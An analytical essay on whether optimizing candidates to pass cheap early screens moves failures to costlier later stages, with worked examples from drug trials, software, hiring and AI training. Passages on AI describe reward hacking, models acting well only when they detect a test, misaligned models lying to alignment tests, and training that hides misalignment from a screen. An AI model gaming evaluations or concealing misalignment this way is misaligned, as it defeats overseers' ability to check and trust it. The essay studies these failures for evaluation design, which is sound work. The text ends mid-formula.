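# Does optimizing to pass early screens move failures to later, costlier stages?

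## Staged screening and three meanings of "failures move later"

Staged screening means testing candidates in sequence and advancing only those that pass. The candidates may be drugs, software releases, job applicants or AI models. Early tests are usually cheap and approximate. Later tests cost more and come closer to real use, and the last is often real use itself.

A common worry about staged screening is that working hard to pass the early tests only postpones failures to stages where they do more damage. Part of this worry is true by arithmetic alone. Whether the rest is true depends on what "failures move later" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and failures can move later in one sense but not in another.

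### Why cheap tests come first

Drug developers begin with laboratory and animal studies, then run three phases of human trials. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Step 3: Clinical Research*, the first phase involves 20 to 100 people over several months, and the third involves 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. Software teams run automated tests on each new build. They then try it on a small share of live traffic (a "canary" release) before releasing it to everyone, as Google's *Canarying Releases* describes. Employers tend to start with questionnaires and end with work samples or structured interviews. AI developers test a model during training, then add targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) before launch, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. For health care,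 *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) adds a step before broad release, such as a clinical pilot or a staged rollout.

Running the cheaper tests first saves money because an organization pays for the first test on every candidate but for each later test only on the candidates still in the running. For this reason, the US Office of Personnel Management's *Multiple Hurdles Guide* (2022) advises federal agencies to reserve the costliest assessments for the best-qualified applicants. In *Dynamic screening* (2022), a theoretical paper on multi-stage selection, the decision-maker similarly limits how many candidates reach the advanced stages because those stages are more accurate and more costly.

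"Cheapest first" is only an approximation, though. When a candidate must pass every test, the order with the lowest average cost ranks tests by cost divided by the probability of rejection, lowest ratio first. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) credits this rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth. If a $10 test rejects one candidate in twenty and a $60 test rejects half, the ratios are 200 and 120, so the $60 test should go first. That order costs an average of $65 per candidate ($60 plus half of $10), while the reverse costs $67 ($10 plus 95% of $60). *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves the general rule by comparing any two neighbouring tests in this way and swapping them if they are in the wrong order.

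Their proof assumes that the tests are independent and that pass rates stay fixed. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when tests are correlated, which means that no known fast method always works. The assumption of fixed pass rates matters more here, because optimizing against a test changes its pass rate. If developers alter every candidate until it passes, the early test rejects none of them and no longer reduces late testing. It can then help only by making the candidates better.

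### Rejecting, modifying and Goodhart's law

A *screen* is an early, cheap test that decides whether a candidate goes on to the next stage. A *late stage* is a later test, or real use, where failure costs more and the results reveal more of what matters. A *sound* candidate is one that would succeed at the late stage, and an *escape* is an unsound candidate that passes the screen. How well a screen works depends largely on its *predictive validity*, which is the correlation across candidates between the screen's score and real late-stage quality.

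Organizations can use screens to *reject* what fails or to *modify* it until it passes. Employers mostly reject, while programmers usually respond to a failed test by changing the code. AI developers also modify what fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as typically alternating between tests and post-training (refinement of a model after its initial, general training) until the results meet the desired specifications.

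Modifying a candidate can fix its flaws or only help it pass the screen. The *repair fraction* is the share of candidates that become sound among those that developers modify until they pass. It can be low because of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a program may recognize the test inputs and return memorized answers. Another cause, specific to AI, is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and then misbehave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues consider most pre-release safety evaluations too narrow, unrepresentative, and generally recognizable as tests. Researchers can estimate a repair fraction before real use with a *held-out test*, which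 checks the same requirements but was unavailable to developers while they were improving the candidate.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

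Goodhart's law is a tendency whose severity varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very wide margin. Their proof assumes independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both the goal and the gap between measure and goal are rare.

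### Three claims and one hundred candidates

"Failures move later" can mean any of the following:

1. The *late share* rises. This is the fraction of all failures that occur at the late stage.
2. The *late failure rate* rises. This is the fraction of candidates reaching the late stage that fail there.
3. Late failures per success rise, in number or in cost.

An invented example shows how much these meanings differ. Of 100 candidates, 40 have a fault that the screen can detect, 50 have a fault that only the late stage can detect, and 10 are sound. The organization can reject the 40 or modify them until they pass. The modification might fix the fault in all 40 or only hide it.

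| | Reject the 40 | Cure the 40 | Disguise the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at the screen | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the late stage | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Fail at the late stage | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Succeed | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Late share | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Late failure rate | 83% | 50% | 90% |
| Late failures per success | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The late share rises from 56% to 100% whether the modification cures the defect or only disguises it, so it can't be used to distinguish the best outcome in the table from the worst. It reaches 100% in both cases because no candidate fails the screen for good, which means every remaining failure is late.

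The number of late failures can also mislead, because it can rise even as the late failure rate falls. Suppose the modification repairs 20 of the 40 candidates and only hides the flaws in the other 20. Now 70 candidates fail late, up from 50 under rejection. But 30 succeed instead of 10, so the late failure rate drops from 83% to 70%, and late failures per success fall from 5 to about 2.3. Where a real case falls between the two extremes depends on the repair fraction.

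When there is a single late stage, the late failure rate and the number of late failures per success always move in the same direction, because the number per success is the rate divided by one minus the rate. They move by different amounts, though, and a rise in the rate from 83% to 90% nearly doubles the failures per success, from 5 to 9. If the screen in the same example costs $1 per candidate and the late stage costs $100, each success costs $610 under rejection, $202 under cure and $1,010 under disguise, excluding the price of the modifications.

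Disguise gives the same late results as having no screen, with 90 failures and 10 successes. The organization loses the benefit of its screen, but the candidates are no worse. This corresponds to the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, working to pass the screen would also spoil some of the 10 sound candidates and push the late failure rate above 90%.

### What would count as evidence

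A count of failures by stage is enough to calculate the late share, provided the counting rule stays the same. The table counts where each candidate ends up. Counting every failed test run instead would give 40 early failures in the cure and disguise columns too, and late shares of 56% and 69%.

A claim about the late failure rate needs counts of the candidates that entered the late stage and those that failed there. It also needs a comparison of similar candidates that faced the same late stage after different amounts of optimization against the screen. Otherwise, harder problems or a stricter final test could explain a rise in the rate. Whether disguising a candidate's flaws to pass the screen looks harmful or merely useless depends on whether the alternative is rejection at the screen or no screening at all.

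Calculating late failures per success requires a count of successes, and testing the claim about cost requires prices for each stage, for the modifications and for the harm a late failure does. Drug research has some of these figures. For instance, *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* reports 1.79 Phase 3 trials per approved product. A single figure like this describes the burden at one time, so showing that optimization increased it would require a comparison with the burden under less optimization.

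### Is later really costlier?

People who worry about late failures assume that these cost more than early ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field.

In drug development, the assumption that later failures cost more holds up well. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates average cash costs of $11.8 million for the nonclinical stage, $7.1 million for Phase 1, $21.0 million for Phase 2 and $89.3 million for Phase 3. On these averages, a drug that fails at the end of Phase 3 has cost about $129 million, roughly eleven times as much as one that fails before human trials. The nonclinical figure is the least certain, since it comes from a ratio in earlier work. Early stages still take a good part of total spending, because many candidates go through them for each one that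 reaches the market. The nonclinical share of spending per approved drug is 6.8% for the successful drug alone, 27.0% once failures are included, and 40.2% once the cost of tying up capital is also added.

In two software datasets, the time needed to fix a mistake rose much less with delay than many engineers believe. One much-copied chart shows the cost of a fix rising fortyfold between the requirements stage and acceptance testing, before the product ships. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation for the belief in a steep rise to a 1981 textbook and related work by the same author, then looked at 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The median coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing. Requirements mistakes took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system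 testing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) found that fix times for 7,000 defects from one project grew roughly with the square root of the distance between the phase where the mistake arose and the phase where someone found it. Four times the distance therefore meant about twice the time.

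These results weaken the folklore about delay during development, but the data of Menzies and colleagues stop at delivery, and what happens after that matters most here. All 171 projects used the same structured method, with built-in reviews, so other teams may fare differently. For defects found after delivery, Menzies and colleagues pass on reports from industry experts that fixes on large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much as early ones, but the underlying data are unavailable. Teams can also reduce the damage by first sending only a small share of traffic to a new version, called a canary. In Google's worked example, a canary that fails 20% of its requests produces an overall error rate of only 1% if it receives 5% of the traffic.

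In hiring, later assessments cost more to run because agencies deliberately put the more expensive ones later. The cost of a bad hire is separate. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Improving Federal Hiring Through Better Assessment* sensibly cites that cost as a reason to assess applicants well, but an employer would need to measure it before comparing it with the cost of more interviews.

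The consequences of a late failure probably vary more for AI models than in any of the other fields. Bengio and colleagues describe developers gathering feedback after release and updating their systems to fix the problems it reveals, so some failures may require little more than a software patch. Others cause harm before anyone notices, and an update cannot undo it.

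## Theory: rejecting candidates that fail an imperfect screen

An organization that only rejects candidates doesn't make any of them better or worse. Under the simplest assumptions about the screen's errors, stricter rejection reduces late failures on all three measures because it stops more unsound candidates early. Where those assumptions don't hold, strict rejection can be useless or even harmful.

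### A correlation and two thresholds

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models screening to explain why drug research became less productive after 1950 while its tools improved enormously. In the model, every candidate has a score on the screen and a true quality that only the late stage reveals. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is the screen's predictive validity. A candidate passes if its score reaches one threshold and is sound if its quality reaches another.

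The *positive predictive value* is the share of passing candidates that are sound:

positive predictive value = P(passes and is sound) / P(passes)

The late failure rate is one minus the share of passing candidates that are sound. It depends on how strongly screen results correlate with soundness, how strict the screen is and how rare sound candidates are.

Scannell and Bosley also express the effect of a screen as a change in the odds, meaning the ratio of sound to unsound candidates. The screen multiplies the odds by the pass rate of sound candidates divided by the pass rate of unsound ones. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the rejecting screen passed all 10 sound candidates and 50 of the 90 unsound ones. This multiplied the odds by 1.8 and cut late failures per success from 9 to 5. A screen that passes sound and unsound candidates at the same rate does not change the late failure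 rate, however many candidates it rejects.

A stricter threshold rejects more sound candidates as well as more flawed ones. This loss of sound candidates is the main drawback of strict rejection, and a count of late failures does not measure it.

### Higher scores, fewer failures, more disappointment

The normal model makes it easy to calculate what happens as scores rise. Measure score (*s*) and quality (*q*) in standard deviations above or below the average candidate, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Then

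q = r × s + √(1 − r²) × e

where *e* is random, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and independent of the score. These weights give quality a variance of 1 and the right correlation with the score. A candidate with score *s* therefore has an expected quality of *r* times *s*, and the remaining spread around that expectation is √(1 − r²) at every score. If failure means quality below some bar *c*, the chance of failure is

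P(failure) = Φ((c − r × s) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a screen with r = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Score | Expected quality | Gap between score and expected quality | Late failure rate, bar at 0 | Late failure rate, bar at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 72% |

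If candidates need at least average quality to succeed later, the late failure rate falls from about 28% at a score of 1 to 4% at a score of 3. Over the same range, the gap between score and expected quality triples. Stricter selection therefore reduces late failures even as the gap grows, so the gap alone is a misleading measure of how well the screen works.

In the last column, the bar is a quality of 2, which only 2.3% of unscreened candidates reach. Candidates that score 3 are about twelve times as likely to reach it, but 72% of them still fail. A high late failure rate is therefore weak evidence against a screen, since it may only mean that success is rare. A tougher final standard can also raise the late failure rate by itself. At a score of 3, raising the bar from 0 to 2 increases the rate from 4% to 72% with no change in the screen or the candidates.

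### When a better screen beats more candidates

An organization that wants better survivors can improve its screen or test more candidates and keep only the top scorers. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than testing ten times as many candidates. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, restates the result for a general audience and adds that the improvement can sometimes outweigh a hundredfold increase in the number of candidates.

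This follows from the formula for expected quality, which is r times the average score. Suppose r is 0.5 and the organization advances the best 1 in 10,000 candidates, whose average score is 3.96. Testing ten times as many candidates and advancing the same number raises the average score to 4.48, which increases expected quality by 0.5 times 0.52, or 0.26. Raising r to 0.6 instead increases it by 0.1 times 3.96, or 0.40. The gain from a better screen applies to the whole score, while extra candidates add only a little to a score that is already extreme.

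With a looser screen, the comparison comes out the other way. The table gives late failure rates under the same model.

| | Advance the best 1 in 100 | Advance the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 87% | 65% |
| r = 0.6 | 81% | 48% |
| r = 0.5, ten times as many candidates | 77% | 54% |
| r = 0.5, a hundred times as many | 65% | 43% |

"Quality beats quantity" therefore applies to highly selective searches. Scannell and colleagues limit it to settings where fewer than about 10% of candidates are good enough, which fits laboratory drug research better than human trials. Within those limits, they estimate that raising validity from 0.5 to 0.7 across all the work before human trials could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters Phase 1.

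Several weak screens in a row don't easily make up for one good one. Scannell and Bosley compared series of tests in which a tenth of the original candidates are sound and the top tenth on each test clear its threshold. One test with a correlation of 0.9 required screening 14 candidates for each sound one found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. The single strong test also had the highest positive predictive value.

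All these numbers depend on the normal distribution. When Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes differed in predictable ways. The most important differences for strict selection come from the shape of the error distribution.

### The optimizer's curse

The growing gap between score and quality is an example of a more general effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated.

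Their simplest case has three options, all worth exactly 0, with estimates that carry independent random errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2. It is smaller when the options truly differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is picked 73% of the time. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original article had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

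Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate toward the value expected before seeing it. In the normal model above, this means replacing a score of *s* with an expected quality of *r* times *s*. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so the organization advances the same candidates and they fail at the same rate, but it now expects that rate. If some estimates are noisier than others, the adjustment pulls the noisier ones further and can change which candidate wins.

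Online experiments show the same bias. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies overestimate the benefits of product changes they launch because of good results in randomized trials. The paper's remedy is also a form of Bayesian shrinkage. A drop between early and late results is therefore normal after any selection and does not by itself show that selection raised the late failure rate.

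### When errors have heavier tails than quality

In the normal model, very large errors are extremely rare. Some screens make them more often, perhaps because a machine occasionally malfunctions or because a few candidates happen to exploit a flaw in the test. At a high enough threshold, most of the candidates that pass do so because of these errors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of passing candidates returns to the population average as the passing threshold rises without limit. This happens because extremely high scores almost always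 come from extreme errors, so the top scorers have about average quality. If the errors instead have tails thinner than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of passing candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Suppose, as an invented example, that quality and ordinary error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fault adds 10 points to the score of one candidate in every thousand, regardless of quality. Failure means below-average quality, so half of the candidates would fail without a screen. A threshold of 0 cuts the late failure rate to 25%, and a threshold of 2 cuts it to 4.5%. At a threshold of 4, the rate rises to 15%, because faulty scores make up almost a third of those that pass. At a threshold of 6, nearly all passing scores are faulty and the rate is 49%, almost as high as with no screen.

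So strict selection can raise the late failure rate even if no one modifies a candidate or tries to game the test. Compared with no screening, though, it only wastes effort, as in the weak form of Goodhart's law.

A strict screen can also be worse than no screen if the size of its errors depends on candidates' quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score is exactly right for very good and very bad candidates, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But extremely high scores come mostly from middling candidates with lucky errors. If success requires a quality of 2, the late failure rate is 97.7% without a screen, about 83% with a threshold of 2, and 99.8% with a threshold of 4.

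Kwa and colleagues tested whether real screens behave like this by studying two *reward models*, which are AI models that score other models' outputs in place of human judges. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of text samples and also searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous case, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. However, their search did not cover all possible text, and light tails alone would not rule out problems. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true quality eventually declines when developers optimize hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Someone designing a screen therefore has to check both for rare, extreme errors and for whether the top scorers are a different kind of candidate from the rest.

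### When an extra stage makes selection worse

*Dynamic screening* shows that adding a second, more accurate test before the final decision can make results worse when the organization must accept a fixed share of candidates.

In its main example, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a first test has an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Accepting the top 5% on this test gives an average true value of about 0.926. If the organization instead gives the top 10% a second test, with an error of at most 0.2, and accepts the half that scores higher on it, the average falls to about 0.922, even though the second test is more accurate. To have extra candidates to choose from at the second stage, the organization had to lower its first threshold. This let in weaker candidates, and some of these pass the second test by luck.

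The loss in this example is tiny, and it occurs only if the organization ignores the first score once a candidate has passed. An organization that combined both scores could not do worse on average, because it could give the new score no weight. The problem also disappears when the organization accepts most candidates (more than about 70% in this example), and a long series of lenient stages approaches perfect selection. The result still matters for organizations that judge each stage separately and accept very few candidates.

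Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can lower the positive predictive value if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with quality. Such a test mostly repeats the first test's errors. Among candidates with equal first scores, a high second score can then indicate lower quality, because it suggests that the first score came from the shared error. So agreement between two early tests is poor evidence that either predicts late success. Tests that predict quality but have little else in common are more informative together, though fewer candidates pass them all.

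### Why a good screen can look useless

Checking a screen by comparing early scores with late results among only the candidates that passed usually makes the screen look worse than it is, a problem known as *range restriction*. These candidates all have fairly high scores, so their scores differ less than those of the full group. The screen's prediction errors remain as large as before, so they account for more of the remaining differences in quality.

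Let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among survivors divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. In the normal model, scores now contribute a spread of *r* times *u* to quality, while everything else still contributes √(1 − r²). The correlation among survivors is the first of these divided by the total spread:

correlation among survivors = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For a screen with r = 0.5 that passes the top tenth of candidates, *u* is 0.41 and the correlation among survivors is 0.23. The score accounts for 25% of the variance in quality among all candidates but only about 5% among those that passed. If failure means below-average quality, the screen still cuts the late failure rate from 50% to about 16%. In an illustration from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the correlation falls even more, from 0.88 in the full group to 0.15 in the selected group.

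*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes how the US Army Air Corps let 1,036 soldiers begin pilot training during the Second World War regardless of their aptitude test scores. Among all the trainees, every test had a statistically significant positive correlation with success in training. Among only those who would have met the admission standards in force at the end of the war, some tests had no significant correlation with success, and one had a negative correlation. An air force that admitted only candidates who met those standards might therefore have discarded useful tests.

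Most organizations can't run such an experiment because they never find out how the rejected candidates would have done. Scannell and colleagues point out that this makes the validity of drug screens very hard to measure. Only a tiny fraction of candidates reach human trials, and those have all passed the earlier tests. Even with complete data, it would take a sample in the hundreds to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

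If the organization knows the spread of scores among everyone it tested, it can run the formula backward. With *U* as the standard deviation among all candidates divided by that among survivors,

r = r′ × U / √(1 − r′² + r′² × U²)

where r′ is the correlation among survivors. In the example, r′ is 0.23 and *U* is 2.43, and the formula returns the original 0.5. This version applies when the score itself decided who passed. Selection on several measures calls for a more general correction, such as the one that *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies to medical students admitted on both school grades and test scores.

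Carretta and Ree describe an objection to such corrections by Damos, who argued in 1996 that range restriction was a "red herring" in pilot selection because airlines never test an unrestricted population. They answer that the relevant comparison group is the people who apply, not the general public. That seems right for judging a screen, since it chooses among actual applicants. It also limits how far an organization should correct, because using the spread of the general population would exaggerate the screen's value.

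The correction assumes that quality rises in a straight line with the score and that the spread around that line is the same at every score. Carretta and Ree report a check by Held and Foley on 147,288 US Navy enlistment scores, in which corrected correlations were always closer to the true ones than uncorrected correlations, though they were less accurate when selection was extreme. Heavy-tailed errors would violate the straight-line assumption at the high scores that strict selection keeps. A weak correlation among top scorers could then be a real loss of validity, which the correction would wrongly treat as an effect of selection. One way to check is to let a few lower-scoring candidates through and see whether they fail less often than those at the very top.

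## Theory: changing candidates until they pass

If a screen only rejects candidates, its error rates are enough to predict what reaches the late stage, because the candidates themselves don't change. But a screen that sorted the original candidates well may sort modified ones badly. Late-stage results then depend mostly on the repair fraction, the share of modified candidates that become sound.

### One test, used in two ways

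In March 2025 Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference with a numerical example about AI. Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals they intend. 10% of the ideas work. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose they run the test only at the end of training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea picked at random. Of every 100 models they train, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% without the test.

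Now suppose they penalize the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a very small change can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably replace detectable misalignment with undetectable misalignment. Nearly every model would pass, and only about 10% would be aligned.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule if each attempt is an independent draw. The 10% is a judgement about how training behaves, and MacDermott presents it as one, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training. This judgement amounts to assuming a repair fraction of about zero.

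MacDermott also gives a deliberately silly example. Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from a chatbot. Alice and Bob used the same test, but only Bob gave people a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it.

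Real development falls between these two cases. Developers use the scores from earlier attempts to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott accepts that this can fit a model to the quirks of the test, but considers it a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test directly.

### What the 50% takes for granted

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. Suppose, as an extreme case, that either all the training ideas work or none do, with a 10% chance that they all work. Each model still has a 10% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep retrying will eventually get a pass in either case, so their final model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if they had no test. A model that passes on the first attempt would still have a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after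 one failure would have only a 10% chance, because the failure is evidence that the ideas don't work.

Real ideas are less closely linked than that, but they are not independent. A direct reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the same community produces them, often with nearly identical methods. Each failed run should therefore lower developers' confidence in the remaining ideas. The reply also recommends using the test on throwaway runs to learn which ideas are bad. This makes better use of failures than drawing again from the same list.

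Retrying also achieves little when sound candidates are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned, as MacDermott acknowledges. Raising that chance above 50% would take seven independent tests of the same quality, and tests of the same property seldom make independent errors. *Context disaster*, an Arbital page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a lack of passing candidates can eventually lead people to lower the standard, as when someone tries to write a sorting program by filtering randomly generated code and nothing passes.

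Developers who reject failing models must also pay for the discarded runs. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so developers need between five and six runs on average for each pass, and there is a 37% chance that the first five all fail. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion. An organization that can afford only one run cannot realistically reject a model that fails, because it would be left with nothing.

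The reply's main objection is to the comparison itself. With either method, as with any screen, passing multiplies the odds that a candidate is sound by the pass rate of sound candidates divided by that of unsound ones. Training on the test can change both this ratio and the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example of rejection, the ratio is 9 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If training on the test makes it worthless, the ratio falls to 1, but the odds are still better than with rejection if training also raises the share of aligned models above 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a share of 25% is enough to match rejection. A test that no longer distinguishes good models from bad therefore doesn't by itself show that training failed, because the same would happen if every model were good.

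Timing may affect whether training on a test could raise the share of sound models that much. The reply's example is a test that just asks a model whether it is aligned. A highly capable misaligned model can lie, so the answer is weak evidence at the end of training. Early on, while the model is too weak to lie well, the same question might help select honest models, and developers could arrange later training to favour those. The final test would then be useless, but more of the models might be aligned. This isn't guaranteed, and training on some tests would lower the share of sound models. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, an honest model with minor flaws does worse than a dishonest one that admits nothing.

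### How many repairs have to be real

The earlier example of 100 candidates gives a way to put a number on this. A screen there could detect the faults of 40 candidates, 50 had faults that only the late stage could detect, and 10 were sound. Let *f* be the repair fraction for the 40. If the organization modifies all of them until they pass, 100 candidates reach the late stage and 10 + 40*f* succeed, so

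late failure rate = 0.9 − 0.4*f*

Rejecting the 40 gave a late failure rate of 83%. The two are equal when *f* is 1/6.

| | Late failure rate | Late tests per success | Late failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the 40 | 83% | 6 | 5 |
| Modify, *f* = 0 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Modify, *f* = 1/6 | 83% | 6 | 5 |
| Modify, *f* = 1/4 | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Modify, *f* = 1/2 | 70% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Modify, *f* = 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |

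Modifying candidates beats rejecting them on every measure in the table when more than 1/6 of modifications fix the underlying defect. This is a low threshold, since the other modifications can all just hide the defect from the screen.

The figure of 1/6 is also the share of sound candidates among those that pass unaided (10 of 60). Modification adds a second group of candidates to these. The late failure rate falls if the second group has a larger share of sound candidates than the first, and rises if it has a smaller one. So to lower the late failure rate, the repair fraction must always exceed the share of sound candidates among those that pass unaided. In MacDermott's example that share is 50%, so modification would need to leave at least half of the failing models aligned. In a field where only 2% of the candidates that pass a screen succeed later, a repair fraction of 5% would be enough.

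The better a screen is at sorting unmodified candidates, the more an organization loses by letting people change candidates until they pass.

The total number of late failures can still rise, from 50 under rejection to 80 at a repair fraction of 1/4. An organization that needs only 10 successes could start with 50 candidates instead of 100 and would have 40 late failures. The total matters more than the rate if the organization sends every candidate it has to the late stage and a single failure there could do irreparable harm.

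Modification also has a price. Take the earlier costs of $1 per screen and $100 per late test, at which each success cost $610 under rejection. Let *m* be the cost of modifying one candidate, including any retests. Each modified candidate then costs an extra $100 + *m* and yields *f* successes on average, so modifying is cheaper when

*f* > (100 + *m*) / 610

If modifications are free, the threshold is about 16%. At $100 each it is 33%, and above $510 no repair fraction is high enough.

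### When honest work is the cheaper way to pass

Two things lower the repair fraction. The first is that a candidate may have several faults. If half of the 40 candidates also have a fault that the screen can't detect, even honest repairs of the visible faults leave *f* at 50%. The second is gaming. Economists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when people prefer gaming to real improvement.

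Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a student with limited effort. The teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, while cheating raises only the test score and copying raises only the homework score. Suppose one unit of studying adds 2 points to each score, and one unit of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the score it affects. Cheating or copying is then the more efficient way to raise a single score. But matching one unit of studying on both scores takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total, so studying takes less effort when both scores count.

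The general condition for this example adds the two exchange rates:

(study's effect on test / cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

If the sum is at least 1, the student does best under some weighting of the two scores by spending all available effort on studying. If cheating and copying each add 5 instead of 3, the sum is 0.8, and the student won't study at all under any grading scheme that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version of this for any number of actions and scores. They also show that if any such scheme can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can.

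The weights still have to be right. In the first case, if the scores rise in proportion to effort, the teacher can encourage studying by making the test worth anything from one third to two thirds of the grade. At 80%, a unit of cheating is worth 2.4 points and a unit of studying 2, so the student cheats, even though the available actions haven't changed. Giving one measure a heavy weight can therefore lead people to game it instead of improving.

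This favours screens that combine tests which one real improvement would pass together, but which would each take a separate trick to pass without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. It can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food would raise both its ratings and its number of visitors. They don't regard secrecy as a dependable alternative, because people learn about a rule by watching its decisions.

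Their student always wants a higher score, whereas a screen usually has a pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect what it measures. A pass mark can make gaming worthwhile once part of the screen is passed. Suppose the student's homework already passes and only the test score is 2 points short. Studying now takes one unit of effort and cheating takes 2/3, so the student cheats, even though gaming the whole screen from scratch would not have saved effort. People who modify a candidate are often in this position, because only one test still fails and an honest repair gains nothing on the tests that the candidate already passes.

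Pressure to pass can also affect qualities that the screen doesn't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Basic skills are measurable and curiosity or clear thinking is not. If time spent on one leaves less for the other, a bonus for test scores draws effort away from whatever the test misses. If working on one makes the other easier, the bonus helps both. When the measured task has no measurement error, and teachers do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

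B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

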